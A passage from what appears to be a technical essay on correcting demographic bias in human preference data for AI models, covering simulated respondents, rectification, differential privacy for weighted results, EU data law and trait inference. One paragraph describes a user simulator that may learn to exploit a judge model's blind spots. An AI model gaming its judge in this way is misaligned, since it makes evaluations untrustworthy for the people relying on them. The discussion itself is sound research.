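
Suppose the model predicts that 45% of 10,000 older people prefer A. The developer then asks 100 randomly chosen older people, and 30% of them prefer A. For those same 100, the model had predicted 44%. The average gap is 30 − 44 = −14 points, so the corrected estimate is 45 − 14 = 31%.

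The correction removes the model's bias because the model's predictions are, on average, off by the same amount in the sample as in the large file. Only a small adjustment for chance remains. The model predicted 44% support for A among the 100 people and 45% among older people in general, which suggests that the sample leans slightly towards B. The estimate is therefore one point above the plain human result.

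The benefit over using the 100 human answers alone is greater precision. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, show that if well-scaled predictions explain a share R² of the variation in people's answers and the large file is big enough, then

effective sample size ≈ n / (1 − R²)

With an R² of 10%, 100 answers are worth about 111. On HUMAINE, traits explained only about 1% of the variation in raters' judging habits. If they explain as little of the variation in people's votes, 100 answers are worth only about 101. The gain could be larger for an average over many prompts, such as how often older people prefer one model to another, because predictions can then also use the text of the responses.

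Poor predictions can make the estimate less precise than one based on the human answers alone. A tuned version therefore multiplies every prediction by a number λ between 0 and 1, chosen from the human sample to minimise the estimate's variance. When λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human answers. In the example, a λ of 0.3 gives 0.3 × 45 + (30 − 0.3 × 44) = 30.3%.

### How much the simulation adds

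In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested rectification on three American survey questions about food intake, living standards and the Supreme Court. Simulation alone missed the true average by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. With 100 human answers and a tuned λ, the error fell to between 3% and 5%.

Most of that improvement came from the human answers, whose plain average would also have been unbiased. The simulation raised the effective sample size by only 1% to 7% on average, and by 14% at best. The tuned values of λ averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, so the simulated answers had little influence. With λ fixed at 1, the effective sample size fell by 32% to 43%.

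Developers can also use human answers to fine-tune the simulator, but they can't reuse the same answers for the correction. With 1,000 answers to divide, Krsteski and colleagues got the lowest bias by using 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction.

A correction for the whole population can make a subgroup's estimate worse. On the food question, applying one correction to everyone reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. The model had been more accurate for women, so the average correction was wrong for them.

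Wei and Zhu tried the method on a larger scale, with 37 opinion questions from the General Social Survey and 46 health questions from the National Health Interview Survey. Their large files came from the American Community Survey, and each covered more than three million people. They compared language models with ordinary statistical models trained on survey answers.

| Source of the predictions | Gain in effective sample size, health | Gain in effective sample size, opinions |
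|---|---|---|
| Statistical model trained on earlier years | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| Statistical model trained on the same survey | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Best language model | 2.6% | 2.8% |

Wei and Zhu conclude that AI predictions can augment surveys but not replace them. Language models are most useful for new questions, which have no training data. When predicting people's ratings of their own health, GPT-5-mini did about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 answers. This matters for preference data because almost every comparison between two newly written responses is a new question. Even so, a gain of 3% is equivalent to adding three people to a sample of 100.

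### Why the correction fails for a missing group

Rectification needs human answers from the group concerned. Suppose the model predicts that 75% of young people, 55% of middle-aged people and 50% of older people prefer A. The first two predictions are five points too high, and the third is 20 points too high. If only young and middle-aged raters took part, the measured error would be five points. Subtracting five points from every group's prediction would put older people at 45% and the population at 54%, so A would win when it should narrowly lose.

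The calculation would not reveal the error. Thousands of simulated older people would make the margin of error look small, but the estimate would depend on the untested assumption that the model is as wrong about older people as about everyone else. Without that assumption, the simulated answers do not narrow the worst-case bounds from the previous section. Wei and Zhu also warn that the method does not correct for people the survey did not cover, and that it becomes unstable when a group has very few human answers.

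Simulated people can also make a gap harder to notice. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* compares a million artificial profiles of Koreans, published by the chipmaker NVIDIA, with official statistics. Each of the 204 groups defined by sex, age and province contained at least one profile, and each group's share was within 1.81 percentage points of the official figure. Raking improved the match further. A dataset of votes simulated from these profiles would pass these demographic checks even though no human had voted.

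A developer can test the simulation by withholding the ratings of a group that does have raters, simulating that group's answers and measuring the error. This gives a rough idea of how far to trust the simulation for missing groups. But people who are missing because of their language or lack of internet access have probably also written less of the text that models learn from, so the error for them may be larger. A small random sample of them would give a better estimate of that error.

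### Training and judging models on simulated opinion

Errors in simulated opinion can also carry over into models trained on it, and an evaluation that uses the same simulation may not detect them. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that older people like long, formal answers. A chatbot trained on that model's simulated votes will learn to give longer, more formal answers, and it will score well if the same model also simulates the older people who evaluate it. Using a different model for the evaluation helps only if its mistakes are different, and models trained on similar text may share them.

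*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes a related danger in training simulators. Its method trains a simulator to write replies that a judge model cannot distinguish from a real user's. If the judge has systematic blind spots, the simulator may learn to exploit them instead of becoming more like a person. The improvements also held up when humans did the judging, a check that a second language model could not have replaced.

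*PRISM-X* (2026) compares simulated and human users as judges of chatbots. The two groups shared several preferences, including mild ones for flattering answers and for specific answers. But when a response tried to build a relationship with the user, the odds that humans would rank it best rose by 12%, while the odds that simulated users would do so fell by about 4%. The simulated users also wrote differently from real people, which changed how the chatbots behaved, so a simulated panel may be judging behaviour that real users would not see.

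Simulated votes show only what a model predicts, and they also lack the authority that Coyne describes because nobody in the group took part or agreed to be represented.

A safer use of simulations is to decide where to collect human responses. Suh and colleagues suggest using them to pilot surveys and to identify groups that need more respondents. A developer could simulate responses to thousands of comparisons, find those on which older people seem likely to disagree with everyone else, and show these to a small number of older raters. The developer should still choose some comparisons at random, because the simulation may miss some disagreements.

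## What weighting costs in privacy

Reweighting lets a developer avoid recruiting new raters, but it requires facts about the existing ones that many people consider private. Age and education are fairly harmless, but the extra traits that helped in Pew's tests of opt-in polls were political. PRISM records ethnicity and religion, and HUMAINE records ethnicity and politics. These facts can leak from the developer's files, which link each person's traits to their judgments, or from published results, which may let an outsider work out how somebody voted.

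### Rare raters are easy to pick out

Developers usually replace raters' names with code numbers, but a combination of traits can still identify someone. Someone who knows that a retired Sikh neighbour took part in a study can look for the only Sikh over 65 in the file, then read that person's political views and everything they wrote to the chatbot. PRISM asked people to discuss their values and local controversies, so those messages can be revealing.

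More detailed cells correct more bias but leave more raters alone in their cell. With 300 raters and equally common cells, 6% of raters are alone when the cells use PRISM's groupings of age, gender and ethnicity, and 94% are alone once education, region and party are added. These shares are almost the same as the shares of empty cells calculated earlier. In real data, raters concentrate in the common cells, and those left alone come mostly from small minorities.

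Someone who is the only person in the sample with their combination of traits is identifiable mainly to people who know they took part. In a country of 250 million adults, the 5,184 cells of the most detailed grouping would hold about 48,000 people each on average, so a stranger could not name the rater from these traits. A relative or colleague who knew that the rater had taken part could find the record at once. The raters with the largest weights come from groups that are scarce in the sample, so they tend to be the easiest for such an observer to find.

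Weights can reveal raters' traits. In the three-age-group example, everyone with a weight of 7 is older. Publishing the weights next to the votes would reveal each rater's age group even if the developer had deleted the age column.

### Differential privacy

Results can reveal how a person voted even after names and traits are deleted. The weighted share that prefers response A in the example is 49%. If one older rater had chosen A instead of B, it would be 49.7%. An observer who knew the other 999 votes could deduce the last one from the exact figure. Few observers know that much, but a leaderboard that publishes its scores before and after one person votes can reveal the same information.

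Differential privacy limits such inferences by adding random noise to what a developer publishes. Drechsler and Bailie (2026), in *The Complexities of Differential Privacy for Survey Data*, explain that the guarantee is a property of the procedure that produces a result, whereas older approaches looked for safe properties in the data. In its original form, the guarantee covers any two datasets that differ in one person's record, and any set of possible results:

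P(result from one dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(result from the other)

The number ε is the privacy loss. At ε = 0.1, changing one person's record can make no result more than about 11% likelier.

The noise needed depends on the privacy loss and on the sensitivity, which is the most that a result can change when one record changes. The studies below use a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy. It measures privacy loss by a number ρ (rho) and allows normally distributed noise with

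standard deviation = sensitivity / √(2ρ)

A smaller ρ means more noise and better protection. If an observer knows every vote but one and thinks the last rater equally likely to have chosen A or B, they have a 50% chance of guessing that vote correctly. Seeing the published figure raises that chance to at most 59% if ρ is 0.1, and at most 76% if ρ is 1.

### How large weights increase the noise

One vote out of 1,000 can move an unweighted share by 1/1000, or 0.1 points. If the weights average 1, the sensitivity of a weighted share is the largest weight divided by the number of raters, which is 7/1000 in the example, or 0.7 points. At ρ = 0.1, weighting raises the standard deviation of the noise from 0.2 points to 1.6.

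The whole increase is due to the 50 older raters. A young rater's vote moves the weighted result by only 0.04 points, so far less noise would hide it. But older raters, whose views weighting is meant to bring in, would lose privacy if a developer weighted the result without adding noise. With the noise still at 0.2 points, the observer could guess an older rater's vote correctly about 94% of the time.

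The added noise is tolerable for a single result. The weighted estimate already has a standard error of 2.8 points from sampling, and the noise raises the total to 3.2. The noise is a bigger problem when a correction uses finer cells. In the earlier variant with technology-minded older raters, splitting the older group by interest in technology removed a bias of 10.5 points but gave ten people a weight of 28, which raises the noise to 6.3 points.

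| Weighting | Remaining bias | Typical error, one result at ρ = 0.1 | Typical error, one result at ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 10.5 | 11.0 | 11.9 |
| Age and interest in technology | 0 | 7.8 | 20.3 |

The typical error, in percentage points, combines bias, sampling error and noise. The finer cells are worth using at ρ = 0.1, but at ρ = 0.01, a tenth of the privacy loss, the noise they require is larger than the bias they remove.

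### Shrinking the weights

Between using the full weights and ignoring them, a developer can choose a compromise. Seeman, Si and Reiter (2024), in *Differentially Private Finite Population Estimation via Survey Weight Regularization*, move all the weights towards equality by a proportion λ. With weights that average 1,

new weight = (1 − λ) × old weight + λ

When λ is 0, the weights stay as they are, and when λ is 1, everyone counts equally. When λ is 0.5, the older raters' weight falls from 7 to 4 and the estimate moves from 49% to 56%. This is similar to trimming, but it changes every weight, not only the largest.

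Let W be the largest weight before shrinking, n the number of raters, and the gap the difference between the unweighted and weighted results. The error added by the noise and the shrinking is then

mean squared error = [(1 − λ)W + λ]² / (2ρn²) + (λ × gap)²

The first term is the variance of the noise, which falls as λ rises. The second is the square of the bias that returns.

Seeman and colleagues prove that the best λ is always above zero if the weights can be unequal. For a very small λ, the noise term falls in proportion to λ, while the bias term rises only in proportion to λ², so a little shrinking always removes more error than it adds. In the example, the best λ is only about 0.01, which lowers the top weight from 7 to 6.94 and hardly changes the error.

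The formula also shows when weighting is not worth its noise. Using the weights at all reduces the error only if

gap > √((W − 1) / (2ρ)) / n

With W = 7, ρ = 0.1 and 1,000 raters, the threshold is about 0.5 points, so the 14-point correction in the example easily exceeds it.

The developer can't calculate the best λ directly, because the gap depends on confidential votes. Seeman and colleagues therefore use part of the permitted privacy loss to choose λ at random, favoring values that give a smaller error. They use the rest for the noisy estimate, and a further amount if they also publish a margin of error.

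They tried this on 9,420 American families from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which deliberately includes extra low-income families. Without weights, the survey overstates the national poverty rate by 2.2 points. If ρ were 0.0001, as in a survey that split a total of 0.1 over 1,000 results, the threshold would be 1.4 points, so weighting would still help a little. The researchers also assigned each family a random coin toss. Weighting changed the share of heads by 0.4 points by chance, and at that ρ it would be better to leave the weights out.

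They advise considering which gaps are plausible before looking at the confidential data. For preference data, a developer could get a rough idea of these from public datasets such as PRISM.

### Small samples and many published results

The threshold is inversely proportional to the number of raters, so the problem is worst for small samples. If the example had 100 raters in the same proportions, the threshold would be 5.5 points, and full weighting would need nearly 16 points of noise, more than the bias that weighting removes.

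Publishing many results has a similar effect because privacy losses add up. If the same raters contribute to 100 published shares and the total ρ must stay at 0.1, each share gets a ρ of 0.001. The noise on each share is then ten times as large, the same as for a single result from 100 raters. The table assumes that every result needs the same 14-point correction. Errors are in percentage points and exclude sampling error.

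| Raters | Results published | Smallest gap worth correcting | Best λ | Error with full weights | Error with best λ | Error without weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 14.0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.7 | 0.10 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 14.0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 5.5 | 0.56 | 15.7 | 11.3 | 14.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 17.3 | 1 | 49.5 | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| 100 | 1 | 5.5 | 0.56 | 15.7 | 11.3 | 14.2 |

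Beyond about 650 results, the developer would do better to ignore the weights, even though the raw results are 14 points off. A leaderboard can easily have about that many results. One with HUMAINE's dimensions, 28 models scored within each of 22 groups, would have 616.

National statistical offices face the same problem on a larger scale. Drechsler and Bailie consider a survey that publishes 64,000 counts with a total ε of 10, the highest value they treat as giving meaningful protection. Each count would need noise with a standard deviation of about 9,000 people. The US Census Bureau's American Community Survey produces more than 11 billion statistics a year, and the Bureau concluded in 2022 that "the science does not yet exist" to apply differential privacy to it.

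### Weights that depend on other raters

So far the weights have been fixed, but post-stratification calculates them by counting raters. Differential privacy has to cover every dataset that could have arisen, including one with a single older rater. That rater would have a weight of 350, so their vote alone would move the result by 35 points. At ρ = 0.1 the noise would need a standard deviation of 78 points, which would make the published figure useless.

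Raking and modeled weights have the same difficulty in a less obvious form. Drechsler and Bailie point out that changing one person's record can change everyone else's weight in the survey. They say research on this problem is at an early stage.

A developer can avoid this problem by setting a maximum weight before collecting any data, or by treating the number of raters in each group as public. A maximum weight limits the sensitivity but leaves some bias when a group turns out to be very small. If the group counts are public, the earlier calculations hold, but the guarantee no longer fully hides which group a rater belongs to. That matters little in a group of 50, but it could expose someone who is the only member of their group.

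### Estimates for small groups

A developer who wants to know what each group thinks, not just the population as a whole, has to publish results based on far fewer people. *Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation* (Das and Drechsler, 2026) studies how much estimates for small geographic areas reveal about individuals. Its statistical model uses partial pooling, as MRP does. The paper assumes that a statistical agency publishes a random draw from the range of plausible values rather than the single best estimate. The uncertainty in the estimate then provides the noise that protects privacy, so the agency doesn't have to add any.

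They calculated ρ for poverty rates in 2,462 areas of the American Community Survey and for smoking rates in 52 areas of Washington state.

| | Poverty, US | Smoking, Washington state |
|---|---|---|
| Typical number of people per area | 1,217 | 120 |
| Largest weight in a typical area, relative to the area's average | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| Median ρ | 0.048 | 0.188 |
| Highest ρ | 1.51 | 17.4 |

Unequal weights explained the differences in privacy loss between areas better than sample size did. Privacy loss (ρ) grows with the square of the sensitivity, so an area whose top weight is seven times the average has about 50 times the loss of an equally weighted one. With equal weights, the median ρ for poverty would have been 0.0009. The area with the highest loss, in Washington, had 42 respondents and a top weight about ten times the average. Its ρ was 17.4, high enough that an observer who knew all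 the other answers could be almost certain whether the most heavily weighted person smoked.

Two of the findings are encouraging for MRP users. Partial pooling reduces privacy loss because a small area's estimate depends less on the few people who live there. In Washington, it lowered ρ by a factor of about five in the typical area. Publishing all the areas together also causes hardly more privacy loss than publishing only the most exposed one. The total loss for the 2,462 poverty rates is 1.51, whereas adding up the areas' separate losses would give 195. The total is so much smaller because each person belongs to one area and barely affects the estimates for the others. The same would be true of a single question reported by age group, but not of hundreds of questions answered by the same raters.

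The true losses are larger than these figures because Das and Drechsler treat the weights and the estimated variances as fixed, although survey organisations calculate both from respondents' data. Das and Drechsler recommend trimming the largest weights and want agencies to publish the ratio of the largest weight to the average weight alongside the sample size.

### Special categories in EU law

Noise protects raters from readers of the published results but not from the developer, which needs the raw traits to calculate the weights. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations from processing special categories of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. Age, gender, education and country of residence are not special categories,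 though they are still personal data when linked to an identifiable person. A developer can therefore weight by age and education under the ordinary rules, but needs an exception to weight by ethnicity or political party.

Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, and the obvious one for raters, because a developer can ask for it when asking about religion. But relying on consent can bring back the bias that weighting is meant to remove. If people who refuse to state their religion judge responses differently from those who agree, the weighted data will represent only the members of each faith who were willing to disclose it. Consent must also be freely given, which is harder to show when the raters are the developer's own employees.

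### What Article 4a allows

The EU's AI Act contains another exception, for correcting bias. It originally covered only providers (developers) of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which came into force on 27 July 2026, widened the exception by adding Article 4a to the Act. The exception now also covers deployers (professional users) of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, including most chatbots.

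Everyone who relies on it must meet six conditions, on top of the GDPR's own rules:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not correct the bias effectively.
- Technical measures limit the reuse of the data and protect it, for example through pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
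- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it strictly needed these data and why others would not do.

For systems that are not high-risk, the processing must also be strictly necessary to deal with biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 4a permits this processing but does not require it.

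The article doesn't mention raters or weights, so how its conditions apply to preference data is a matter of interpretation, and several fit awkwardly. The ban on sharing seems to rule out releasing an open dataset like PRISM with people's ethnicity attached, unless the release has consent or some other basis. It might also prevent a recruitment platform from passing raters' ethnicity to the developer. Because the data must be deleted, a developer who later wanted to weight the same votes to a different population would have to ask the raters for their ethnicity again.

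The condition on other data is the hardest to meet. Simulated respondents have given weak results, which suggests that synthetic data would often be an inadequate substitute. But the developer would also have to show that less sensitive traits would not be enough. If adding ethnicity to weights based on age, education and region barely changed the result, it would be hard to argue that processing ethnicity was strictly necessary. Public datasets whose raters agreed to share these traits could help the developer test this.

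### Whether weighting preference data counts as correcting bias

In statistics, bias is any systematic difference between an estimate and the population value. Article 4a covers only bias that is likely to cause one of the kinds of harm it lists. A leaderboard that ranks a chatbot two places too high because most voters are young is statistically biased, but it probably doesn't threaten anyone's fundamental rights. Weighting its votes by political party is therefore unlikely to qualify under Article 4a.

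The case is stronger for judgments of toxic or hateful language, where raters' ethnicity and gender can influence what the model learns to treat as harmless. If the model then fails to recognise abuse aimed at a minority, or wrongly flags the way its members write, that could amount to discrimination. Article 4a also singles out systems in which "data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This could describe a chatbot whose responses go to raters and whose next version learns from their choices, though the legislators may have had other feedback loops in mind. The only example in the European Parliament and Council's preamble is a tool that assesses applications for public permits or licences, which is very different from preference training.

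A developer could strengthen its case for strict necessity by measuring how much weighting by ethnicity changes the rate at which a model misses abuse. A clear change would be evidence of both a harm and a need. If the change was below the threshold that Seeman and colleagues derived, a differentially private result would be more accurate without the weights, and the claim of strict necessity would be weak.

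### How wide the exception should be

Two regulators reviewed the draft of Article 4a. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they supported the extension in principle but wanted to limit it to biases whose effects are "sufficiently serious" to justify using such data. They argued that exceptions should be narrow because EU law prohibits processing special categories of data in principle. The draft had required only that the processing be "necessary", or "necessary and proportionate" for systems that are not high-risk. The regulators asked for strict necessity, and the legislators adopted it.

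Their opinion also gives the main arguments for wider use. Uncorrected bias may harm more people than the correction puts at risk, since it affects everyone whose data the system later processes and perhaps society as a whole. Also, no list of high-risk systems can be complete, so a system outside the list may still do serious damage. The first argument is attractive for preference data, because a few thousand raters would bear the privacy risk and millions of users could benefit.

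That argument works only if the weights make a real difference, and the evidence so far doesn't show that ethnicity or politics usually has much effect on how people judge chatbots. Raters are also easier to ask for consent than most people whose data end up in AI systems. The strict version of Article 4a therefore seems reasonable for preference data, at least until somebody shows that relying on consent leaves a harmful bias uncorrected.

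Official guidance may settle some of these questions. The European Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act that will cover bias detection, according to *A view from Brussels* (2026) from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The EDPB is also revising its advice on when data count as anonymous, and so fall outside the GDPR, in the draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Chatzitheodorou explains in *It's all 'relative'* that the draft would allow the same data to be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify people. A recruitment platform could keep raters' names and send the developer only votes and cell numbers, which might then be anonymous for the developer. Anonymity becomes harder to argue as the cells get finer, because a rater who is alone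 in a cell is easier to recognise. A separate reform of the GDPR is still under negotiation. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that national governments agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition of personal data.

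## Correcting with less information about each rater

The corrections described so far work best with every rater's traits and a table showing how common each combination of traits is in the population. Other methods make do with less:

| Method | Needed about each rater | Needed about the population | Result | Given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds from separate totals | All traits | Separate totals | A range of estimates | A single answer |
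| Randomised response | Traits masked by chance | Group shares | An estimate | Precision, above all for small groups |
| Guessed traits | Name and address | Group shares | An estimate | Accuracy and consent |
| Population-proportional alignment | Nothing | Nothing | Responses in proportion to raters' first choices | Any link to the public |
| Worst-group training | A group label, or a number linking the rater's choices | Nothing | A model that protects the worst-served group | Proportional influence |

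### Separate totals instead of a full table

MRP needs a table with the size of every cell. Census offices often withhold such detailed tables for small areas to protect privacy, and most censuses don't ask about party. Analysts usually estimate the missing cell sizes by assuming how the traits combine, as raking does. *Bounding MrP* (Marbach, 2026) avoids this assumption by calculating the lowest and highest estimates that any table with the known totals could give.

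Take the population from the raking example, in which 50% of people are under 45 and 30% have a degree. Suppose that MRP predicts this support for response A:

| | Degree | No degree |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 70% | 60% |
| 45 and over | 50% | 20% |

Let x be the share of the population that is under 45 and has a degree. The totals then fix the other three cells, and the estimate is

70% × x + 60% × (0.5 − x) + 50% × (0.3 − x) + 20% × (0.2 + x) = 49% − 20% × x

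Since x can be anything from 0 to 0.3, support for A lies between 43% and 49%. Raking put x at 0.2, which gives 45%. Response B wins whatever the true table is, so picking the winner here doesn't require knowing that table.

The width of the range depends on how strongly the traits interact. Here a degree raises support for A by 10 points among younger people and by 30 among older ones, and x is multiplied by the 20-point difference. If a degree had the same effect at every age, x would drop out and every table would give the same estimate. With more traits, a computer finds the two ends of the range by linear programming, a standard method for minimising or maximising a weighted sum under constraints. The analyst can add other known facts as constraints, such as that no child under ten has a doctorate.

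Marbach tried the method on four Swiss referendums in 26 cantons. The census supplied a joint table of age, gender and education, and election results supplied the total for each party. The bounds were 1.6 percentage points wide on average. In three of the four referendums, even the least accurate estimates within the bounds had a lower average squared error than MRP estimates using the census traits alone. When Marbach let the effect of party vary with age, gender and education, the bounds widened to an average of 4.6 points.

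The second application covers support for same-sex marriage in 174 American state senate districts, without data on how age combines with race, gender and education. Marbach describes these bounds as narrow too, but gives no average width. The typical error against actual referendum results was between 10 and 13 points, whichever values within the bounds an analyst chose. Such bounds cover only the uncertainty about the table, and most of the error came from elsewhere. Adding age did not make the estimates more accurate either. An earlier study had reported a gain from adding it, but Marbach traced this to a coding error that gave each age group the effect of the next younger one.

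For preference data, this method requires a developer to know less about the population, but raters must still reveal their party because the model uses it. The method would suit a leaderboard like HUMAINE if the leaderboard's model allowed age and politics to interact. The bounds would then show whether the missing table could change the ranking.

### Masking a trait with chance

Randomised response, which Warner proposed in 1965, hides the trait from the developer too. Before answering a yes-or-no question about the trait, each rater privately uses a random device, such as a spinner. Depending on the result, they either answer truthfully, with probability p, or give the opposite answer, with probability 1 − p. Nobody else sees the result, so a rater who answers yes can deny having the trait.

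The developer can still work out how common the trait is. As *Cryptographic Randomized Response Techniques* explains, the share who answer yes should be

reported share = p × true share + (1 − p) × (1 − true share)

and rearranging this gives

true share = (reported share − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

Suppose p is 0.75 and 5% of raters have the trait. Then 3.75% of raters have the trait and report it, and 23.75% report it without having it. Of the 27.5% who report the trait, only about 14% have it. The formula recovers the 5%, since (27.5% − 25%) / 0.5 = 5%, but with 1,000 raters the estimate has a standard error of 2.8 points, compared with 0.7 if everyone answered truthfully.

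This is a form of differential privacy that each rater applies before giving an answer. A yes is three times as likely from someone with the trait as from someone without it, so ε is log 3, or 1.1. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) notes that widening the difference between these two probabilities makes the estimate more accurate but reduces privacy. If p were 0.9, the standard error would fall to 1.4 points, but 32% of those who answered yes would have the trait.

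Masking does more damage to an estimate of the group's preferences. Suppose 20% of people with the trait prefer response A, compared with 60% of everyone else. Among raters who report the trait, 55% prefer A, because most of them don't have it. Among the other raters, 59% prefer A. Masking has reduced a 40-point difference to about five points.

The developer can undo this on average by giving each rater who reported the trait a weight of 1.5 and the others a weight of −0.5. On average, a rater with the trait then counts as 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 1, and a rater without it counts as 0.25 × 1.5 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0. The weighted average of the votes therefore estimates support among people with the trait only, but it is very noisy when the trait is rare. The table shows approximate standard errors for the estimate of the group's support for A with 1,000 raters.

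| Raters with the trait | Truthful answers | Masked answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 points | 35 points |
| 20% | 3 points | 9 points |
| 40% | 2 points | 4 points |

At 5%, the masked estimate is useless. The developer would need about 37,000 raters to match the precision of 1,000 truthful ones.

A correction for the whole population depends less on the small group, but masking can still make it less accurate than no correction. Suppose 10% of the population has the trait but only 5% of the raters do. True support for A is then 56%, and the unweighted estimate is 58%. With truthful answers, weighting removes the bias and leaves a typical error of 1.5 points. With masked answers, the typical error is 3.0 points, more than the 2.5 points from ignoring the trait. A developer who weighted by the reported trait without accounting for the masking would get 58.8%, which is further from the true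 figure than the unweighted estimate.

Randomised response is therefore a reasonable choice for common traits, such as support for a large party, when there are many raters, but a poor choice for small minorities, who often have the most to fear from disclosure.

### Guessing traits that raters did not give

A developer could also guess traits instead of asking about them. The usual American method for race, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines two census figures. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) gives the rule, in which a person's probability of belonging to a group is proportional to

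share of people with that surname who belong to the group × share of the group's members who live in that area

For example, suppose that 70% of people with a rater's surname are White and 30% are Black, and that the rater's area is home to 0.01% of White Americans and 0.03% of Black Americans. The products are 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 for White and 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.009 for Black, so the probability that the rater is Black is 0.009 / 0.016, or 56%. The rule assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race.

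*STRATA* (2025) reports that this method gave the wrong race for 15.1% of Florida voters. The method missed 99% of people in the "Other" category and often classified members of minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as White. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) puts the precision of one widely used name-only classifier at about 75%, averaged over racial categories, so on average about a quarter of the people assigned to a category don't belong there.

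Some names are also missing from the census list, which covers 90% of the population. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (2021) found that using national averages for the missing names overstated the share of Hispanic and Black authors in a database of scientific papers and understated the share of Asian authors.

If the method identifies mainly Black raters who live in mostly Black areas, it will give them extra weight and treat Black raters in affluent areas as White. Because of these uneven errors, the weighted data could match the census and still misrepresent what Black Americans think.

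Guessing raters' traits from what they write, for example by having a language model estimate their age or politics from their prompts, could add another bias. The guesses may depend on the same opinions whose balance the weights are supposed to correct. If the model identifies only the conservatives who write stereotypically conservative messages, only they will get extra weight, and conservatives will look more uniform than they are.

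The ethical objection is that guessing creates sensitive data about people who never agreed to provide it. The method assigns a race, possibly the wrong one, to raters who declined to state theirs, and gives them no chance to correct it. It also needs surnames and addresses, which identify people far more directly than race does. Recruitment platforms can withhold these from developers, who would then have to collect more personal data to guess race.

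LinkedIn has taken these objections seriously in a related task, checking whether its ranking systems work equally well for different racial groups. Only about 6% of its American members have stated their race. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company first tried weighting those members' data to correct for self-selection. The results pointed in the right direction, but their size was hard to calibrate. The company now masks the stated answers with a six-category version of randomised response, then combines them with guesses based on surname and location.

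The team that holds the demographic data and the team that holds the ranking results exchange only encrypted records, and they decrypt only group totals. The system calculates its guesses as needed, never stores them on disk and deletes them afterwards. LinkedIn also rejected a design that would have stored the masked answers, because even a deliberately falsified label could permanently attach to a person. Osoba and colleagues warn that hidden data could be traced back to individuals or later used to discriminate, that trust could be lost, and that these harms are worst for the people the measurement is meant to protect.

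These safeguards limit the damage from a leak, but they don't mean that anyone has consented. Raters, unlike most of LinkedIn's members, are already answering questions for the developer. Asking them directly is more accurate and, if they can decline, gives them a say.

### Inferring opinion groups from the votes

Population-proportional alignment doesn't use raters' traits. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) defines a group as all the raters who would rank the same response first. The method aims to make the model give each response about as often as raters rank it first. With standard preference training, if 51% of raters prefer A to B, a model that simply maximises its reward always gives A, even though the other 49% prefer B.

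Raters usually compare two responses at a time, so the developer doesn't see their full rankings. But the comparisons do limit how large each group can be. Everyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to each of its rivals, so the group cannot be larger than the response's share of the votes against its strongest rival. If u is this upper limit, the algorithm sets

probability of a response = u for that response / sum of u over all responses

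Kim and colleagues give an example with three responses, in which two-thirds of raters prefer 1 to 2, two-thirds prefer 1 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 2 to 3. At least two very different pools of raters would produce exactly these votes:

| Response | Ranked first in pool X | Ranked first in pool Y | Upper limit | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 0% | 33% | 25% |
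| 3 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 25% |

No algorithm can determine from the votes which pool they came from, so the output is a compromise that gives every group at least three-quarters of its proper share in either case. In general, the guaranteed fraction is one divided by the sum of the upper limits, which the developer can calculate from the votes.

The method satisfies four axioms, or formal requirements:

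- Monotonicity: if some raters move a response up their ranking, its probability does not fall.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred one is at least as probable.
- Population-proportional alignment: each response's probability is at least some guaranteed fraction of the share of raters who rank it first.
- Population-bounded manipulability: there is a limit on how far a group can raise the probability of its favourite by misreporting its other preferences. A group with a share s can reach (1 + s)/2 at most, so a group of 20% could never get above 60%.

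Standard reward-based training violates the last two. But the proportional guarantee can be weak. With M responses, no method that uses only pairwise votes can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share, which is 20% when there are ten responses.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, then on a small Qwen language model. One of the three language-model tests used 1,000 simulated raters with favourite colours. The other two used responses that GPT-4.1 wrote for two invented groups, which differed in expertise or preferred style and made up 80% and 20% of the raters. The win rate is how often raters would prefer the result to a random film or to the original model's answer. The proportionality score is the fraction of its proper share that the worst-represented group received.

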